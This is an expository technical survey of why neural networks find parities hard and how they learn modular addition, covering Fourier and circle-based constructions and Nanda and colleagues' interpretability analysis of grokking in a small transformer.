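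These bounds are averages over a family of possible targets. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out that such results guarantee that at least one target is hard for gradient descent, even if it can learn most of the others efficiently. The statistical query argument gives no bound for a single known function, since a learner can output that function without making any queries.

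Yet networks also struggle with fixed parities, such as the parity of all d bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, random Gaussian starting weights and a little random noise in each training step. They proved that, on any fixed parity over enough bits, such a network's advantage over guessing stays exponentially small unless it trains for exponentially many steps. At ordinary settings, the proof applies only to parities over several hundred bits or more, whereas networks fail in practice at about 30.

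The starting weights can determine whether gradient descent learns a parity. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that gradient descent can efficiently learn the parity of all the input bits if every starting weight is randomly +1 or −1. Adding enough Gaussian noise to those weights prevents this.

The other gap is that the statistical query model allows errors chosen by an adversary, whereas the errors in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) come from estimating each gradient from a few random examples. With one example per step, the gradient can reveal the example. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, used this to build a starting network that SGD can train to learn parities, or anything else that some efficient algorithm can learn. Gradient descent that averages over all examples, with a modest amount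 of noise, can't do the same from any starting network. Their network is in effect a computer that runs another learning algorithm, so we can infer little about ordinary networks from it.

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves a limit on training ordinary two-layer networks with SGD, without adding artificial noise. The target is sin(u·x), where x is a list of d random Gaussian numbers and u is a hidden direction of length √d. When the weights are far from the direction of u, the useful part of the gradient is exponentially small, so the weights move almost at random and their alignment with u stays around 1/√d. The loss hardly changes for at least e^(d^(1/3)) steps, even if the neurons are sines and one of them could match the target exactly. The result depends on d being large, so it does not cover a wave in a single variable.

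Other methods can find the hidden direction when the labels are exact. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) gave an algorithm based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that for some purposes needs only d + 1 noiseless examples. They also showed that no efficient method works if the labels contain a little noise, assuming that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve certain lattice problems used in cryptography.

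### Progress under a flat loss

The bound G²/|H| also suggests that learning should be easier when there are fewer possible targets. If only three of 30 positions matter, there are 4,060 possible subsets instead of a billion, and the signal is small but detectable. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied these sparse parities, with k relevant bits out of n, for n up to 30, k from 2 to 4, and 15 combinations of architecture and size. Every combination could learn the task within 100,000 steps, although at some settings only a fifth of the runs succeeded. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, which is close to the limit for statistical query learners.

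The loss usually stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but Barak and colleagues never saw this in a million runs. Runs from the same starting weights also took similar times, even with different training examples. Both results are evidence against the explanation that SGD searches at random until it gets lucky.

The gradient points towards the relevant bits from the start. Suppose the target is the product of the first two of five bits, each +1 or −1, and one ReLU neuron with all weights equal to 1 is trained with a loss that rewards agreement between its output and the target. The neuron is active when most of the bits are +1, so each weight's gradient is the correlation between this majority vote and a parity, the product of the target and that weight's bit. For the two relevant weights, the weight's own bit cancels,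 which leaves a single bit and a correlation of 3/16. For the other three, the parity has three bits and the correlation is −1/16. The first step of gradient descent therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest, although a single neuron of this kind can't compute the target.

A simplified network shows why the loss hides this. Barak and colleagues split the input into k groups, each with one relevant bit, and let the network multiply together k weighted sums, one per group. The average gradient changes only the relevant weights, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight follows

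dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t).

If each group has 100 bits, the 99 irrelevant ones add a random amount of about ±10 to the sum. At t = 2/3, w has tripled but the network is still right only about 51 per cent of the time. At t = 0.9, w is 10 and accuracy is about 66 per cent. By t = 0.99, w is 100 and the network is always right. In ordinary networks too, Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight grew steadily while the loss was flat. (Researchers have since looked for similar measures of progress in modular addition.)

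### Changing the training examples

Different parities are uncorrelated only because the bits are random and evenly split between 0 and 1. If each bit is 1 with probability 5 per cent, two parities that differ in m positions have a correlation of 0.9^m. For five differing positions this is 0.59, so a partly correct guess does better than chance and the gradient can point toward it.

*Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2024) uses simpler examples in a similar way to teach transformers to add long lists of numbers modulo p. Here the rule is fixed and nothing is hidden. The inputs and the answer are all represented as points on a circle. With 16 random numbers and p = 257, only 1.2 per cent of answers were off by no more than 0.5 per cent of p, which is close to chance. Saxena and colleagues then replaced some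 of the numbers with zeros in many of the training examples, so that about one example in nine had at most three numbers left to add, while 15 per cent still had all 16. The networks learned the short sums first, and accuracy on ordinary random lists rose to 99.8 per cent. The method also worked for 128 numbers modulo 974,269.

Networks trained to compute the parity of all the bits in a string reached 50 per cent accuracy when they trained only on 256-bit strings. Mixing in shorter strings raised accuracy to 99.4 per cent, but a mixture in which every length was equally common left it at 50 per cent. With the same method, networks learned to multiply 16 numbers modulo 257 but not modulo 3,329.

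Zeros make the total smaller, so it wraps round the modulus fewer times, but the number of entries that vary seems to matter more. Saxena and colleagues got almost the same accuracy when they filled the lists with copies of another number, such as 160, instead of zeros. A hundred copies of 160 add up to 16,000, which wraps round the modulus of 257 more than 60 times.

Fewer wraps can help on their own, though. In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs random and sometimes trained the network to predict the sum modulo Kp instead of modulo p, with K between 4 and 9. On a circle, this extra target turns K times more slowly, which makes it easier to learn. For 16 numbers and K = 9, about 95 per cent of the sums fall within roughly half a turn. With 100,000 training examples and p = 257, the network got 93.0 per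 cent of 16-number sums exactly right, compared with 11.8 per cent for training with zeros. With a million examples, training with zeros reached 63.8 per cent.

Kikuchi and colleagues argue that adding zeros creates a mismatch between training and testing. For 32 random numbers modulo 113, three quarters of the test lists contain no zeros. The drawback of their own method is that it requires the total before reduction modulo p. This total is easy to compute when the rule is known, but not when the multipliers are secret and only remainders are available, as in cryptography.

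### Why the addition table is learnable

The table for a + b mod p is a single fixed target, so bounds that average over a family of targets do not apply to it directly. This does not fully explain why networks can learn it, because fixed parities over many bits are hard too. The table is also small. Even if the network had to find hidden multipliers c and d in ca + db mod 113, there would be only 112², or 12,544, possibilities. That is fewer than the 19,600 ways to choose the three relevant bits out of 50 in a parity problem that Barak and colleagues' networks solved. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of symbols to add, and a + b has only two.

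The training data also cover much more of the problem. Thirty per cent of the table for p = 113 is about 3,830 pairs, and each number appears around 34 times in each position. Each training step can use all of these pairs to calculate the gradient, so sampling noise does not hide a weak signal.

Finally, a fast wave is no harder to learn than a slow one when the inputs are one-hot. Suppose p = 7 and every number x is renamed 3x mod 7. A wave that made one turn as x ran from 0 to 7 makes five turns in the new numbering, which for real-valued data is equivalent to two. The network's random starting weights don't depend on the numbering, so both versions are equally easy to learn. With one-hot inputs, the network has a separate weight for each number and can store the wave's value at each one, whereas a network that receives x as a quantity has to produce the extra turns itself.

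## How a network can add on a circle

Waves suit modular addition because angles wrap around, as remainders do. Suppose each number a is placed on a circle at the angle w_k a for frequency k, at the point (cos w_k a, sin w_k a). Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the sum lands on the same point as its remainder.

With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51 degrees apart. The numbers 5 and 4 are at 257 and 206 degrees, which add up to 463 degrees. Removing a full turn leaves 103 degrees, the position of 2, which equals (5 + 4) mod 7.

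### Scoring the answers

The network needs a logit for every possible answer c. A natural choice is the cosine of the angle between c and a + b, which is cos(w_k(a + b − c)). It equals 1 at the right answer and falls as c moves away round the circle. Dropping the subscript k, two standard identities break it into parts:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

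By the first identity, a network with the cosine and sine of w(a + b) can finish the addition with an ordinary output layer, whose weights for answer c are cos(wc) and sin(wc). The second identity is harder to implement because it requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, whereas a network's layers compute weighted sums.

A single frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but only by a small margin. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, these are the scores by distance from the right answer:

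| Steps from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.401 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −1.123 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.277 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives a margin of 0.377, because the answers 1 and 3 are close to 2 on its circle. On the circle of frequency 2, 1 and 3 are 103 degrees from 2, and the nearest wrong answers are 5 and 6. Adding the scores from both frequencies raises the margin to 1.60. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores −0.5 and the margin is 3.5. For any odd p, using every frequency gives a margin of p/2.

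For p = 113, a single frequency gives a margin of only about 0.0015, which is 1 − cos(2π/113). The margin is the same for each of the 56 frequencies, because each one places two wrong answers 1/113 of the way around the circle from the right one. A network could make up for this with large weights, but it would have to multiply its logits by about 1,500 to make the right answer ten times as likely as each of the nearest wrong ones, and weight decay discourages weights that large.

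### How many frequencies are enough

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many frequencies a network needs for a good margin. The estimate assumes that every neuron is a simple neuron, meaning that its input is one cosine in a plus one cosine in b, at the same frequency. Neurons that share a frequency form a frequency cluster, which contributes cos(w_k(a + b − c)) to the logit for c. The estimate also assumes that all clusters contribute equally and that the frequencies are random.

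With m frequencies, the margin is then greater than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Here δ, which is between 0 and 1, sets the required margin. If ρ = 1/2 and δ = π/e³ ≈ 0.156, the condition simplifies to m > ln p. For p = 113, ln p is about 4.7, so five frequencies are enough for an even chance of a margin of at least 0.78, about 500 times the margin from one frequency. For a modulus of a million, 14 frequencies are enough.

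The logarithm appears because a wrong answer scores well only if it is close to the right one on nearly every circle. When p is prime, a random frequency puts each wrong answer at a random place on its circle. The chance that a wrong answer is close on nearly all m circles shrinks exponentially with m, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to p, so each extra frequency allows p to grow by a constant factor.

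McCracken and colleagues present the result as a theorem, but their proof uses two approximations. It replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which they acknowledge is poor for large angles, and it estimates the proportion of bad frequency choices from a volume. These approximations make the exact constants uncertain but do not affect the logarithmic growth. The formula is conservative for p = 113, where five random frequencies reach a margin of 0.78 about nine times in ten.

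Trained networks follow the same pattern. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies learned by transformers and simpler networks for prime and composite moduli from single digits to several thousand. The number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus. The exception was a network with one hidden layer and no embedding layer, which learned nearly all the available frequencies. Adding an embedding layer or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

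### Getting a product from a sum

A hidden layer can produce the necessary products without explicit multiplication. The simplest case is a network whose activation function squares its input. Squaring a sum gives (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v², which contains the product uv along with two other terms.

Take a neuron with input weights cos(wa + φ) for the first number and cos(wb + φ) for the second. Its output is

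(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² = (1 + cos(w(a − b))) × (1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)).

The first factor depends only on the difference between a and b and is the same for every neuron in the frequency cluster. The second factor contains the wave in a + b needed for the addition. Its phase is 2φ because φ appears once with a and once with b.

Now suppose the neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(wc + ψ). Its contribution to that logit is the first factor multiplied by

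cos(wc + ψ) + ½ cos(w(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 2φ + ψ).

The middle term is the score from the circle, shifted by 2φ − ψ. If the shift is not zero, the term peaks in the wrong place, and neurons with different shifts partly cancel one another. The output phase ψ therefore has to be 2φ, which makes the middle term identical for every neuron in the cluster. The other two terms then have phases of 2φ and 4φ, so they differ from neuron to neuron and add up to zero if the phases are evenly spread around the circle.

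Three neurons per frequency are enough for exact cancellation, with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 and frequency 1, they give:

| Phase φ | Input to the neuron | Output after squaring | Answer with the largest output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.12 | 1.26 | 0 |
| 120° | 1.78 | 3.17 | 2 |
| 240° | −0.66 | 0.43 | 5 |

Only the second neuron has its largest output weight at the right answer, 2. But the three contributions add up to a logit of 2.44 for 2 and 1.52 for each of the nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3. The second logit is 0.623 times the first, the same ratio as in the table of scores for a single frequency. Nine neurons of this kind, three for each frequency, can add any two numbers modulo 7.

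### Two false peaks

The factor 1 + cos(w(a − b)) does not cancel. Multiplying it out gives

(1 + cos(w(a − b))) cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(w(2a − c)) + ½ cos(w(2b − c)).

The extra terms are scores for two wrong answers, 2a and 2b, at half strength. Summing over every frequency turns each of the three waves into a single peak, and apart from an overall scale the logit for c is

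−1 + p/2 if c = a + b, + p/4 if c = 2a, + p/4 if c = 2b (all modulo p).

An indicator function is 1 at the right answer and 0 everywhere else. This formula can also peak at wrong answers, so He and colleagues, who proved it, call the result a "flawed indicator". For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 3 and 1, the remainders of 10 and 8. The logits are 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for these two and −1 for the rest. When a and b differ, the right answer's logit is p/4 above the next highest, half the margin that the pure cosine scores would give. When they are equal, the three peaks coincide and the margin is p. In either case, larger weights bring the probability of the right answer as close to 1 as needed.

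The proof assumes a squaring activation, equally strong neurons, the same number of neurons for every frequency and perfect cancellation of the phases. To see how far a real network matches this, He and colleagues trained one with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23, using the whole table. It matched closely:

- the weights of each neuron followed a cosine at a single frequency;
- the output phase was twice the input phase;
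- within a cluster, the phases were spread almost evenly round the circle;
- all 11 frequencies were present, and the neurons had similar strengths.

The average sines and cosines of one, two, three and four times the phase were all close to zero, as expected if the phases are evenly spread. The proof requires this only for two and four times the phase.

They also tested whether a theory about squaring can explain a network that learned with ReLU. After training, they replaced the ReLU with other functions without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸ and the exponential function. It fell to 4.1 per cent with x and 3.6 per cent with x³, about the same as guessing among 23 answers.

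The even spread of phases accounts for this. Shifting φ by half a turn reverses the sign of a neuron's input but leaves its output weights unchanged, because 2φ moves by a full turn. Each neuron therefore has an approximate counterpart with the opposite input and the same output weights. When the pair's contributions are added, any part of the activation function that changes sign with its input cancels. The functions x and x³ cancel entirely, but ReLU, which equals x/2 + |x|/2, loses only the x/2 term and keeps |x|/2.

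In another test, He and colleagues built networks directly from the formula, with 128 equally strong neurons and p = 23. The average cross-entropy loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.03 with four, and was practically zero with all 11. When they used every frequency but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 from giving every answer the same probability. So diverse phases matter at least as much as diverse frequencies.

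### Gromov's solution

A network can avoid the false peaks if it has separate input weights for a and b. (The network that He and colleagues studied applies the same weights to both numbers.) Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down such a solution in closed form. Each neuron has a frequency k and these weights:

- cos(w_k a + φ₁) for the first number;
- cos(w_k b + φ₂) for the second number;
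- cos(w_k c + φ₃) for the answer, where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂.

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random and independent. The doubled phase is the special case φ₁ = φ₂. If the activation squares its input, the neuron's contribution expands into a sum of cosines, and cos(w_k(a + b − c)) is the only one without a leftover phase. The terms that peak at 2a and 2b now have a leftover phase of φ₁ − φ₂ or φ₂ − φ₁, so they also tend to cancel. The construction works for composite moduli too.

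Random phases don't cancel perfectly. With N neurons, the wanted terms add up in proportion to N, while the leftover terms grow only as √N, so the solution becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured this for p = 97 by averaging over 40 random choices of phases:

| Hidden neurons | Accuracy with squaring | Accuracy with ReLU |
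|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5% | 13.2% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% |
| 256 | 100% | 97.9% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% |

Gromov found that the same weights work with ReLU but had no proof. Swaroop and Wang and colleagues have since proved that the ReLU version gives the right sum with probability approaching 1 as the width grows.

In Gromov's experiments, gradient descent found similar weights. The difference φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, and the trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needed. Gromov attributes this to training, which can adjust the phases so that they cancel better than random ones. The construction also extends to some other tables, such as a² + b² mod p. Because the inputs are one-hot, this only requires replacing a and b with a² and b² in the input weights.

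This type of solution is also the best possible in one sense, because it can achieve the largest margin. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) restates a theorem by Depen Morwani and colleagues about squaring networks with at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, or eight for each frequency. If such a network has the largest possible margin over the whole table, then each neuron has one frequency, its phases obey φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, and the network uses every frequency. Margins are comparable only when the size of the weights is limited, since doubling all the weights multiplies the margin by eight. Morwani and colleagues limit an unusual measure of size, so the theorem does not directly cover training with ordinary weight decay.

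The weights can also be close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, instead of smooth cosines. Swaroop trained networks of 256 ReLU neurons with strong weight decay, and their input weights took this shape. A square wave is a cosine plus weaker waves at higher odd multiples of its frequency, so the simple-neuron description captures only its main part. The phases of these main parts still obeyed the sum rule. In ReLU networks built by formula, square-wave input weights were also slightly more accurate than cosines, reaching 79.7 per cent with 128 neurons, compared with 74.8 per cent.

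### ReLU neurons as rectangles under a curve

Squaring produces the wave in a + b by simple algebra, but ReLU has no such expansion. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained the ReLU case by treating the hidden layer as a numerical integral. They studied one-layer transformers with p = 59 and 512 hidden neurons, and fixed the attention weights so that the hidden layer receives essentially just the average of the network's representations of a and b.

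Apart from a constant, a simple neuron with equal phases has the input

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

ReLU lets a positive factor pass straight through, so the size of the first cosine, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, multiplies the output of every neuron in the cluster. (A negative sign is equivalent to shifting all the phases by half a turn, which makes no difference if they are evenly spread.) What remains is a sum over neurons of

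ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ).

This expression gives a curve when plotted against φ, and each neuron samples that curve at its own phase. Multiplying each sample by the gap between neighbouring phases gives the area of a thin rectangle, and the sum of these areas approximates the area under the curve from −π to π.

That area has an exact value. Substituting θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ turns the second cosine into cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)). ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, and the sine part of the expansion cancels by symmetry. This leaves

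cos(w(a + b − c)) × ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

where θ runs from −π/2 to π/2. The result is again the score from the circle. It works because cutting off half of a cosine creates a component at twice the original frequency, and output weights with doubled phases pick out that component.

The main network that Yip and colleagues analysed used four frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most neurons, one frequency explained more than 96 per cent of the variance of the input and more than 98 per cent of that of the output weights. The phases were spread roughly evenly, though with irregular gaps. When they compared the rectangles with the exact integral for all inputs, the error was between 3 and 5 per cent of the integral's average size.

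They also bounded the error without running the network on any inputs. The part of the curve that comes from |x| in the ReLU never has a slope steeper than 2, so each rectangle's error has a limit that depends on the rectangle's width and on how far its edges are from the neuron's phase, which can be read off the weights. Adding up these limits, with an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases, gives one bound for all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c.

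The bounds for the four frequencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 times the integral's average size. Replacing the integral with zero would give an error of 1 on this scale, so the bounds are informative, but they are at least about ten times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute much of the difference to regions where the phases are too crowded or too sparse. Errors from neighbouring regions partly cancel, which the bounds don't account for. The bounds also cover only the integral, so they don't prove that the whole network gives the right answers.

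The explanation fits most networks of this design. In 100 of 151 networks with different random starts, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. The actual integration error was below 0.1 in 82 per cent of the 358 clusters in these networks. Only 54 of the 100 networks passed a test for evenly spaced phases.

The calculation so far predicts that the logits shrink towards zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is then close to zero. But the network's logits hardly depended on this factor. A formula with cos(w(a + b − c)) alone explained 98 per cent of their variance, compared with 86 per cent for a formula that included the factor.

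Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker second wave in the neurons' input weights, with twice the main frequency and a phase of 2φ plus half a turn. On its own, this wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits. When a and b are opposite each other, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the extra term supports the right answer just where the main term fails. In about 84 per cent of the neurons across the 151 networks, the second-strongest wave had double the main frequency.

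## Recovering the algorithm from a trained network

These constructions prove that a network can add on a circle, but finding out whether a trained network does so requires looking inside it. Nanda and colleagues looked for frequencies in the weights of a small transformer, followed them from the input to the logits, and then removed them to see whether the answers depended on them. Other researchers have since repeated parts of this procedure on quite different networks.

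### Preparing the network

The transformer reads a, b and an equals sign and outputs a + b modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the pairs for 40,000 epochs, using all the training pairs in every step and a weight decay of 1. Its final loss on unseen pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the wrong answers together received a probability of about one in four million.

Two connections had so little effect that the analysis left them out. The first was attention from the equals sign to itself, which had a weight of at most 0.4 per cent. Removing it changed nothing. The second was the skip connection that carries the hidden layer's input around the 512 neurons and straight to the output. Setting it to zero raised the loss to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ but did not change the accuracy. Removing the attention heads raised the loss to 24.3, well above the 4.73 that would result from giving every answer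 the same probability.

Without the skip connection, each logit is a weighted sum of the 512 neurons' outputs. The weights form a table called the neuron-to-logit map, which has 113 rows, one per answer, and 512 columns, one per neuron.

### Finding the frequencies

The embedding gives each number a vector of 128 entries. Taking the same entry from every number's vector gives a list of 113 values, which the discrete Fourier transform splits into frequencies. Nanda and colleagues did this for all 128 entries and added up the strength of each frequency. In a random embedding, the 56 frequencies would be about equally strong. In the trained one, only six were clearly above zero, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

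This step shows that the network has placed the numbers on a few circles, but not that the circles matter for the answer. The sixth frequency is a reason not to assume they do.

Attention weights, neurons and logits depend on both a and b, so they need a Fourier transform over both inputs. Its basis functions are products such as cos(w_j a) sin(w_k b). There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 of these, counting those with constant factors, and any table with one value for each pair (a, b) is a weighted sum of them. A wave in a + b is recognisable because in cos(w(a + b)) the products cos(wa) cos(wb) and sin(wa) sin(wb) appear with equal magnitude and opposite signs, whereas in cos(w(a − b)) they have the same sign.

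Only 20 of the 12,769 components of the logits were large. These were the four products of a sine or cosine in a with a sine or cosine in b, at each of the five key frequencies.

Periodic logits alone would be weak evidence, since the correct addition table is itself a sum of waves. But the table contains all 56 frequencies equally, so any five account for only 9 per cent of its variance. It is therefore surprising that the network's logits are concentrated in so few frequencies.

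### From the neurons to the answer

The next step takes the neuron-to-logit map apart. Each column lists one neuron's effect on the 113 answers, and a Fourier transform along that list measures how much of cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) the neuron adds to the logits. Doing this for every neuron gives two lists of 512 numbers per frequency, u_k for the cosine and v_k for the sine. If n is the list of the neurons' outputs for a given a and b, the logit for c is approximately

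Σ [cos(w_k c)(u_k · n) + sin(w_k c)(v_k · n)],

with k running over the five key frequencies. The dot products u_k · n and v_k · n are weighted sums of the neurons' outputs.

Rebuilding the map from these ten patterns left a residual of less than 0.55 per cent of the map's size. The map therefore has a rank of about 10, out of a possible 113, so the 512 neurons in effect pass only ten numbers on to the logits.

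If the network adds on circles, u_k · n should be proportional to cos(w_k(a + b)) and v_k · n to sin(w_k(a + b)). Nanda and colleagues calculated both for every pair and transformed the results. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b),

which is very close to 44.1 cos(w₁₄(a + b)). That single wave explained 93.2 per cent of the variance. Across all ten directions, the figure ranged from 93.2 to 98.2 per cent.

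The research notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* suggest plotting a direction's values over all input pairs to see this more directly. If the values depend only on the sum, they must be the same for 8 + 0 and 4 + 4, so the plot should show diagonal stripes.

Together, these findings predict that the logits are a weighted sum of five cosines, cos(w_k(a + b − c)). Nanda and colleagues fitted the five weights, and the formula explained 95 per cent of the variance across all 1.4 million logits. When they replaced the network's own logits with the formula's, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

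Because the loss fell, the missing 5 per cent does not help the network on unseen pairs, and some of it does harm. The lower loss does not show what the 5 per cent consists of. The map is almost exact, so most of the gap probably arises before it, in neuron outputs that are not quite pure waves in a + b. A high percentage does not rule out other formulas. In the transformer that Yip and colleagues analysed, a formula with an extra factor in a − b also fitted the logits fairly well.

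### Where the products come from

The analysis so far has shown that waves in a + b exist by the time the neurons have produced their outputs. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* argues that the network's accuracy already made this clear, and that the finding doesn't explain how the network computes the sum. Nanda and colleagues offer a partial answer.

They found that the attention from the equals sign to a follows a simple formula:

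1/2 + α(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β(sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b)).

Each head has one frequency and its own α and β, and the formula explained between 97.9 and 99.1 per cent of the variance. In two of the heads, with frequencies 35 and 52, the vectors that the attention weights multiply are also waves at that frequency. A wave times a wave gives the products that addition needs. The other two heads share frequency 42 and have nearly opposite values of α and β, so their variations cancel. Together they just add more of all five waves. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this makes up for weight decay keeping the embeddings small. (Other researchers read the attention layer differently.)

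On this account, attention supplies products at only two of the five frequencies, and the ReLU neurons have to produce the rest. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's output with products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the fit explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. The neurons also affected the logits mainly at their own frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the cluster for frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through cos(w₁₄c) and sin(w₁₄c).

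These fits describe the neurons' outputs, though less well for the remaining 79 neurons, and they don't explain how ReLU produces those outputs. Yip and colleagues call the hidden layer the last black box in this account, and they tried to explain it by treating it as a numerical integral.

### Removing frequencies

A good fit can still miss what the network relies on. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed the trained network and measured the loss again:

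| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' outputs with the fitted products | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons' outputs | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the map reads | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only 40 key-frequency components of the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the ten directions raises the loss above 4.73, the loss from treating all answers as equally likely, so nothing useful is left. Keeping only those directions makes the network perform better than the full network. The ablations therefore support the claim that the key frequencies are both necessary and sufficient.

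Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any key frequency raised the loss significantly, but removing any other did not. Each key frequency gives low scores to some wrong answers that score high at another. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

The ablations show that the network's answers depend on waves in a + b, but they cannot check each step of the calculation. Any mechanism that produced the same waves would pass the same tests.

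### Three phases of training

The ablations can also be used on a partly trained network. Nanda and colleagues turned two of them into progress measures, quantities that change gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs does not seem to improve.

Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only their average and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do with the circles alone. Excluded loss is the loss when the key frequencies are removed from the logits. It is computed on the training pairs and measures how well the network does there without the circles. Removing the key frequencies should barely change the loss of a network that has memorised its examples, because memorised answers are spread over all frequencies.

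| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network's performance on the training pairs hardly changes, but that performance depends increasingly on the key frequencies. On unseen pairs, the memorised part of the logits still outweighs the part that favours the right answer. Keeping only the key frequencies at this stage improves accuracy, which is direct evidence that the circles already work. The sum of the squared weights falls throughout this phase and then drops sharply during cleanup, when the remaining memorisation disappears. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the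 network did not generalise.

Grokking therefore looks sudden only when we don't examine the network's internals. But these measures could not have predicted it, because calculating them requires the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest excluded loss. This version doesn't require knowing the key frequencies, but it still requires knowing that the solution consists of waves. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

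The first two phases may be less distinct than they appear in the table. Swaroop saved ReLU networks with one hidden layer when they first got 99 per cent of the training pairs right. Their accuracy on unseen pairs was zero. Swaroop read off the main frequency and phases of every neuron and built a new network from ideal waves with those values, using square waves for the input weights and cosines for the output weights. These rebuilt networks got 85 per cent of the unseen pairs right. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1 per cent, which is chance, so the information must have come from training.

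Rebuilding also worked on networks that never learned to generalise. When 30 per cent of the training answers were wrong, the trained networks scored 0.4 per cent on unseen pairs, while their rebuilt versions scored 95.8 per cent.

This is consistent with the finding that the transformer made no use of its key frequencies while memorising, because excluded loss measures what the output depends on, while Swaroop measured what could be extracted from the weights. The extraction also helps a lot by making all the waves equally strong and discarding the biases. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases, the networks saved at memorisation reached only 37 to 63 per cent. So at that stage they had many of the right phases but not yet the right proportions.

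### Other runs and other transformers

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random initialisations and training pairs. Each network used three or four key frequencies, which mostly differed between networks. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and keeping only those frequencies lowered it. All five networks finished memorising at around 1,400 epochs, but the later phases began at different times.

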